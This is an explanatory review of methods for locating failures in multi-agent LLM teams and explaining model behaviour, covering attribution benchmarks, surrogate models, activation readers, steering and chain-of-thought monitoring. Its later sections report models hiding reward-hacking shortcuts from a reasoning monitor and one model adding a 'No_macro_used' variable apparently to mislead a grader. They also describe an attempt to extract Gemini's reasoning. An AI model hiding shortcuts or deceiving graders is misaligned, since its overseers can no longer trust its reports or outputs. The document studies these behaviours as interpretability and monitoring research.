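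Naturally occurring mistakes are still hard to find. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first mistake in long agent runs of software engineering, computer use and scientific analysis, though these runs were not specifically by teams. The best of six frontier models found that mistake in 26.8% of the software runs and 32.3% of the computer-use runs. A model with only 4 billion parameters that the researchers trained for this task did better. When it chose the best of several attempts at each task, success on one benchmark rose from 81.8% to 90.2%, without anyone reading an explanation or changing a prompt.

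### When no single step is to blame

In the T-shirt run, either adding the order size to step 1 or having the researcher report both prices in step 2 would fix the email. Under the Who&When rule, the planner is at fault because its step came first. Rahman and colleagues count a step as a mistake only if it was wrong on the evidence available at the time. By that standard the run may contain no mistake, because the planner didn't know about the bulk price and the researcher answered the question it received.

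Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, found that such ambiguity is common. They reviewed 29 of the Who&When cases and considered the label uncertain in 14. Some runs contained several attempts at the task, each with its own error. In others, two agents were at fault, as when a planner told the web agent to click a control that didn't exist and the web agent clicked an unrelated one. GPT-5 agreed with the labels in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones, so low scores on this benchmark partly reflect uncertain labels.

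DoVer therefore treats an attribution as a hypothesis and tests it, much as a person would with AGDebugger. A model divides the run into attempts and proposes an error in each. It then edits the planner's instruction or plan at that point and replays the run three times. These edits turned 18% to 49% of failed attempts into successes, depending on the tasks.

| Tasks | Team's success rate on its first run | Successful replays after an edit |
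|---|---|---|
| Who&When tasks (57) | 9% | 17.6% |
| Easier questions from one of the same sources (45) | 42% | 27.5% |
| School maths problems (2,400) | 91% | 49.0% |

The main experiments don't include unedited replays, so some of these successes may be luck. This is a serious concern for the maths problems, because a team that solves 91% of them might solve many of its failures on a second try. It is less of a concern for the Who&When tasks, where the replays succeeded about twice as often as the team's first runs.

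Of 99 hypotheses about one group of the Who&When tasks, the replays confirmed 16, partly confirmed 5 and refuted 21. The other 57 were inconclusive, often because the agents didn't carry out the edited instruction. In one case, the edit told the web agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent could only scroll one page at a time. The failed edit helped Ma and colleagues find this fault, which rewording a message couldn't have fixed. After they gave the agent a tool for scrolling to the bottom and improved how it read PDF files, DoVer could solve three of the inconclusive cases.

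### Giving one agent responsibility for the result

A developer who knows what kind of failure occurred may have a better idea of what to change. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides a classification of failures called MAST. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) summarises its categories as flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and gaps in checking the work. The T-shirt run arguably fits all three, because no agent had the job of looking for discounts, two agents each held half of the relevant information, and none compared the email with the printer's website. The categories suggest several repairs, but a developer can't tell from them which would work.

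Srinivasan and colleagues compared several ways to fix one kind of failure. They had Claude models write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Either a single agent wrote the program, or a manager divided the work among eight coders running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

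The proposed cause is diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent handles its own part and none takes responsibility for the whole. A model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program, whether any had noticed that it was missing patients, and whether any had tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did each of these less often than single agents did. The researchers then estimated, across all five models, how much of each improvement over the ordinary team these three behaviours could account for.

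| Change from the ordinary team | Extra sepsis cases caught, in percentage points | Share that the three behaviours account for |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 84% |
| One coder as safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Safety document from the manager | 15.2 | 6% |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 62% |
| Group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) | 74% |

The safety lead was responsible for the finished program and could change any file. Giving teams both the lead and the document was the only fix that reliably brought them back to the single agent's level. Having agents review each other's work didn't close the gap, even when the reviewers' instructions emphasised the safety of the whole system. Neither did telling every coder they were personally responsible for safety, or requiring coders to report concerns to the manager.

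Knowing the cause would not have been enough to choose among these repairs. Telling every coder to take responsibility didn't work, though it seems a natural response to diffusion of responsibility. The safety document helped but hardly affected whether agents tested the program or noticed the harm. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made the coders more cautious in their own parts. The diagnosis also came partly from the repairs, because the safety lead's success suggested diffusion of responsibility, and the researchers then checked that explanation against the transcripts.

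In the T-shirt example, the equivalent fix would be to make one agent responsible for the price in the final email and let it reopen any earlier step, since a reviewer who checked only the calculator's work would have approved the $13.

The explanation fitted a second programming task less well. The agents built a news recommender that had to balance popularity against misinformation, and the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap for only one of the five models. With most models, the lead and document together still brought the team's score within a few points of the single agent's. The researchers also tried the same repairs on teams writing consulting proposals, some of which were for unethical requests such as evading sanctions. With Claude Opus 4.1, which had a clear gap on this task, adding an independent ethics lead raised the team's ethics score above the single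 agent's.

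## What can be explained when a model is hard to inspect

The studies of agent teams relied on traces, which anyone who runs the agents can read. But many explanation methods need information from inside a model, which companies that sell access to their models rarely share. A developer who builds on a closed commercial model sends text and gets text back, sometimes with a little extra data.

### What each method needs

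| What the method needs | Methods that use it | Whether closed commercial models provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled text | Counterfactual edits, masking words and counting outputs, CELL, automatic prompt search, asking the model | Yes |
| Output probabilities | Deleting a token and measuring how the output's probability changes | Varies by company and model, and often covers only the likeliest tokens |
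| Gradients | Sequence Salience, JoPA | No |
| Internal states | Activation readers, FLEx, direct changes to the model's activations | No |
| Written reasoning | Reading the chain of thought | Often only in part |

Someone using a closed model can still test any explanation of the form "this sentence caused it", because counterfactual edits require only sampled text. But without access to the model's internals, they have less help deciding which sentence to test first.

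Anyone can get everything in the table from an open model, because its parameters can be downloaded. A company can also get all of it from a closed model that it owns. Anthropic, for example, used an activation reader to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release, though its customers can't do the same.

### Explaining a stand-in for the model

Developers who cannot inspect a closed model can train a surrogate, a second model that imitates some aspect of the closed one and that they can inspect freely. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) presents a surrogate that links sentences in an output to sentences in the prompt.

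1. Collect. Send many prompts to the closed model, save its responses, and convert every sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. Train the surrogate. The surrogate is an energy-based model, which gives each pair of prompt and response a single number called its energy. A low energy means that the two fit together. Training compares each real pair with several false ones.
3. Train an interpreter. This smaller network selects prompt sentences for a given output sentence. Training favours selections that have a low energy with the output sentence, leave behind sentences with a high energy, and are short.
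4. Explain. The user marks an output sentence, and the interpreter selects prompt sentences in a single pass, without calling the closed model.

Leaving out a scaling constant, training in the second step tries to raise this share towards 1:

share for the real pair = e^(−energy of real pair) ÷ sum of e^(−energy) over the real and false pairs

If the real pair has an energy of 1 and two false pairs each have an energy of 3, the real pair's share is 0.37 ÷ (0.37 + 0.05 + 0.05), or about 79%. Lowering the real pair's energy to 0 raises its share to about 91%. Some false pairs contain a response by a person or another model, so that the surrogate learns the closed model's style. Others contain part of a prompt or response from a different example, so that the surrogate learns which sentences belong together.

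The interpreter may explain the surrogate instead of the closed model. A surrogate that has learned which sentences usually go together could easily miss a cause that is about a different subject from its effect. For example, Gemma invented a file name because a formatting rule required it to respond with "NO other text". Such a surrogate would probably link the invented name to a sentence about files rather than to the formatting rule.

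The surrogate also has little chance to learn which standing instructions matter if every prompt in the training data contains the same ones, because the false pairs then contain them too. Rezaee and colleagues try to stop the surrogate from relying on the overall topic by comparing small parts of prompts and responses, but they describe their attributions as observational, not causal. They tested the method on three open models that they treated as closed.

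Using an open model as the stand-in, for instance to compute gradients, carries the same risk.

A developer can check the sentence a surrogate selects by sampling from the real model with and without it in the prompt. With ten samples per version, this takes 20 generations, compared with 310 for testing every sentence in a 30-sentence prompt. A surrogate can therefore be useful even if it is often wrong, provided that someone runs the check. A capable language model could also read the prompt and suggest a sentence, which would avoid training a surrogate.

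### Three ways to read internal states

Activation readers turn a model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token, into words. The three main kinds do this in different ways.

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large, fixed dictionary. People or language models then label each feature by looking at the texts in which it is strongest. The dictionary can be incomplete, and the labels can be hard to interpret.

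An activation oracle is a language model that takes activations as input and can answer questions about them in full sentences. Researchers train it on questions whose answers they already know, for example from the text that produced the activations, so the training covers only the kinds of facts they can look up. The user also has to think of a useful question.

A natural-language autoencoder needs neither a dictionary nor a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, learns to write a description of an activation. The other, the reconstructor, learns to turn the description back into the activation. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, measured as follows:

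fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction ÷ average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A score of 0 means doing no better than guessing the average activation every time, and a score of 1 is perfect. The autoencoders in the paper scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

A description can do well on this score without being true, or even readable. The researchers keep the descriptions readable by first training both copies on summaries written by Claude, but the details are often wrong. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that claims repeated across several tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. They could check only claims about the text, because there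 are no known correct answers for claims about what the model was computing.

### Whether readers help predict the effect of an edit

Karvonen and colleagues tested all three kinds of reader on prompt edits whose effects their CHIVE pipeline had already measured. Claude Opus 4.8 was given a prompt, Gemma-3-27B's response and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. It first used the transcript alone, then each reader, which it could call up to five times. Each call to either of the two autoencoders covered up to 32 tokens. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did the same task.

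The scores below give the chance that a predictor rates a randomly chosen edit that worked above one that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With sparse autoencoder | With natural-language autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.808 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.809 | 0.812 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.746 | 0.654 |

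No reader improved any predictor's score, and both autoencoders significantly lowered Gemini's. The result was the same when Qwen3-8B was the model under study. More calls and more tokens per call didn't help Opus, and neither did an overnight run in which another model, Claude Fable 5, searched for better instructions and settings for each reader.

The readers' outputs usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit would change, but almost never linked them. Karvonen and colleagues found that, for 479 edits that did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated a causal link between the two in only 3 cases (0.6%). Searching the descriptions of every token, instead of only those Opus had chosen, raised this to 1.2%.

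Weaker clues were more common. At least one description supported the proposed cause for 47% of the edits that worked and 30% of those that didn't. But adding these clues to a prediction from the transcript improved the score by only 0.001, so Opus could apparently get nearly all the same information from the prompt.

Opus also had trouble interpreting the absence of a clue. In one case, Gemma recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The proposed edit added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The descriptions didn't mention the difference between models that generate text and models that don't, so Opus lowered its estimate that the edit would work from 50% to 25%. Opus was right, because Gemma kept recommending the same kind of model after the edit.

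In another case, Gemma turned the headline "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected" into a story about secret donations to charity. The proposed edit replaced "Crew" with "Fans". The description at "Crew" mentioned a 1960s television show but not charity, so Opus lowered its estimate of the edit's chance of success from 34% to 20%. This time Opus was wrong to lower it, because the edit removed the charity story.

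This kind of reasoning may explain why Opus more often predicted that an edit would have no effect when it used the natural-language autoencoder. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect, but fell from 73% to 63% on edits that worked. Someone correcting a prompt would be more likely to pass over a good edit.

A description can also suggest a plausible but wrong cause. A user asked Gemma what goals people set on Twitch, a video-streaming site, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as a default value for a different tool, and changing that value stopped the behaviour. The descriptions referred instead to listing famous streamers, which seemed plausible because xQc is one. After reading them, Opus lowered its estimate of the chance that changing the default value would work, from 56% to 32%.

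Karvonen and colleagues treat the test as a proxy for cases where nobody can simply run the edit. But it is close to the real task of correcting prompts, because every behaviour came with a proposed edit and a measured result. The test was limited to open models with 8 and 27 billion parameters, much smaller than the best commercial models, and no people took part. A person who reads a long prompt less carefully than Opus might gain more from a reader, or might be misled more often.

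### Why readers do better on hidden quirks

Karvonen and colleagues chose these three because activation readers had done well in earlier tests. In those tests, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour, and an investigator tries to discover it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) studied a model with a concealed goal, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) evaluates investigation methods on models with hidden behaviours. According to Karvonen and colleagues, readers clearly helped in this kind of test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that AI agents with a natural-language autoencoder were better than agents without one at finding the root cause of the Marks model's misbehaviour, and could find it without seeing the data that had caused it.

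Whether an output can be explained seems to depend on where its cause is. If researchers have trained a model to keep a word secret, an investigator can search the activations at the start of its reply for a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation. The secret word stands out because nothing in the prompt accounts for it.

When a prompt causes the fault, the cause is already in the text. Any good description of the animation script's activations should include the words "max" and "min", along with the rest of the code. The developer has to work out which of these many ordinary items is responsible, and a list of them doesn't show which one.

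Readers may therefore be most useful for faults that come from training, which rewording a prompt can't remove at the source. But Karvonen and colleagues note that the readers' success can depend heavily on how researchers trained the quirk into the model.

### Whether the causes were easy to guess

Supporters of activation readers often recommend using them to generate hypotheses, which can then be tested by other means. The best public evidence for this use comes from case studies by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, but it is disputed whether the readers were needed in those cases.

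In the most practical case, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. One prompt that mentioned vodka got a response in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language well before the model used it. The researchers suspected that the training data contained prompts translated into English with responses left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the data.

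Karvonen and colleagues reply that a language model could have guessed the cause of this behaviour without a reader. They had two older Claude models guess the causes of four behaviours, including this one. In ten attempts each, Opus 4.1 put the translation error first 9 times, while Opus 4.5 put it first 3 times and among its first three guesses 6 times.

A list of guesses takes little effort to produce, so it is fair to expect any reader to do better. But Opus 4.5's results would have left the researchers with several plausible causes and no strong reason to search the training data for this one. The repeated references to Russian gave them a reason. So the reader may have helped them choose among hypotheses, even if they didn't need it to produce one. That is harder to reconcile with the CHIVE results, in which readers didn't help Opus choose, although the language switching was caused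 by training rather than by the prompt.

In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The reader's descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and a separate, slower method that traces the influence of internal features supported this.

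### Changing the internal state instead of the prompt

A natural-language autoencoder also allows a kind of correction that doesn't involve the prompt. Because the reconstructor turns text into activations, a researcher can edit a description and push the model towards the activation reconstructed from the new text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit", and when they changed the rabbit to a mouse, along with related words, the second line ended in "mouse" or "house" in about half of the attempts.

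Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, applied the idea to reasoning, using Qwen3-1.7B on maths problems. Models that reason at length often stop to check their work, with paragraphs that begin with words such as "Wait". The method works at the break between two paragraphs:

1. Describe. The verbalizer writes a description of the activation, ending with a prediction of what text comes next.
2. Edit. A fixed sentence replaces the prediction. One version predicts "Wait, let me double-check that." and the other predicts that the solution continues.
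3. Reconstruct. The reconstructor converts the original and edited descriptions into activations, and the difference between them gives a direction.
4. Steer. The program adds a step in that direction to the model's activation, and the model carries on writing.

new activation = activation + strength × length of activation × direction

The direction has length 1, so a strength of 0.25 adds a step a quarter as long as the activation. Vitenko used this strength at 200 ordinary paragraph breaks and at 200 breaks where the original model had written "Wait" next. The table gives the share of continuations whose next paragraph opened with doubt.

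| Change to the activation | At ordinary breaks | Just before "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Edit that predicts doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Edit that predicts continuation | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random change of the same size | 6.5% | 94.1% |

At ordinary breaks, the doubt edit made doubt about four times as common, while the continuation edit and the random change each lowered it slightly, by the same amount. Just before "Wait", the continuation edit lowered doubt by 22 percentage points and the random change lowered it by 2. The descriptions also contained some information about the next paragraph. They included the word "Wait" before 43.6% of the paragraphs that began with it and before 1.7% of ordinary paragraphs.

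The doubt edit was less successful over a whole solution. Vitenko averaged doubt edits from 35 points in one solution and applied the average at paragraph breaks in new solutions. The number of doubting paragraphs didn't clearly change at any of the three strengths tested. One possible reason is that all 35 points came just before the model expressed doubt, so their activations may already have contained most of what the edit was meant to add.

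Averaging the continuation edits worked much better. On the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, steering with the resulting direction shortened the output by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. An instruction to solve the problem concisely and avoid repetition shortened the output by 34.9% with no clear loss of accuracy. On the 322 questions from earlier experiments, which were harder on average, accuracy was 2.8 points higher with the instruction than with steering. For most developers, a short addition to the prompt would be the better choice.

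Steering removed useful checks as well as useless ones. In a separate set of solutions, only 1.8% of doubting passages turned a wrong answer into a right one, while 41% left a right answer unchanged. But the useful checks may matter on hard problems. On competition problems, steering lowered accuracy by 3 to 7 points in models with 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters.

The experiments show that editing a description can change what a model does next, but not that the original description was a correct explanation. Vitenko did not test whether the verbalizer was needed, and the reconstructor might have produced an equally good direction from two handwritten sentences. The method also requires changing activations while the model runs, which customers of closed models can't do.

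### When the written reasoning is missing or misleading

A chain of thought is the one kind of internal information that a company might plausibly share about a commercial model, since it is already text. But companies have a reason to withhold it, because rivals could use it to train copies. Android Authority's *Can you clone Gemini by asking it enough questions?* (2026) reports that Gemini doesn't normally show its full chain of thought. In one campaign, someone sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract its reasoning, and Google strengthened its protections in response.

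Such defences can affect ordinary research too. While Vitenko was using an OpenAI model to judge maths solutions, OpenAI suspended the account. Vitenko suspects this happened because the model was asked whether each solution would make a good example for teaching a student, which may have looked like an attempt to copy the model. Someone collecting thousands of responses to train a surrogate could also have their account suspended.

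Full access to the reasoning wouldn't guarantee an explanation either, because training can teach a model to leave things out. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), gives an example involving reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. In a small training run, separate from any model that Google released, the scoring process penalised shortcuts that the model mentioned in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

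Signs of the shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while related terms in its reasoning fell by 61%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unadmitted shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while admitted ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. In a comparable run where the scoring process had no access to the reasoning, admissions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

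Pre-release tests of models indicate that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute.

Activation readers might fill some of these gaps, but editing the prompt can sometimes reveal the same influence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the standing instructions included a line of code that assigned a reward to even numbers. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The reward did appear in the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions of Opus's activations. A developer could also have found this influence by deleting the instructions and rerunning the prompt, because Opus then always gave an odd number.

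Some failures can't be traced to a line that a developer could delete. During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to write a script without macros (stored sequences of commands). It used one anyway and added a variable named "No_macro_used", set to "True". Its written output didn't explain why. The descriptions mentioned a grader and presented the variable as a way to mislead it, which is plausible but hard to confirm. A developer who only needs scripts without macros doesn't need to know the reason, since an ordinary program can search each script for them.
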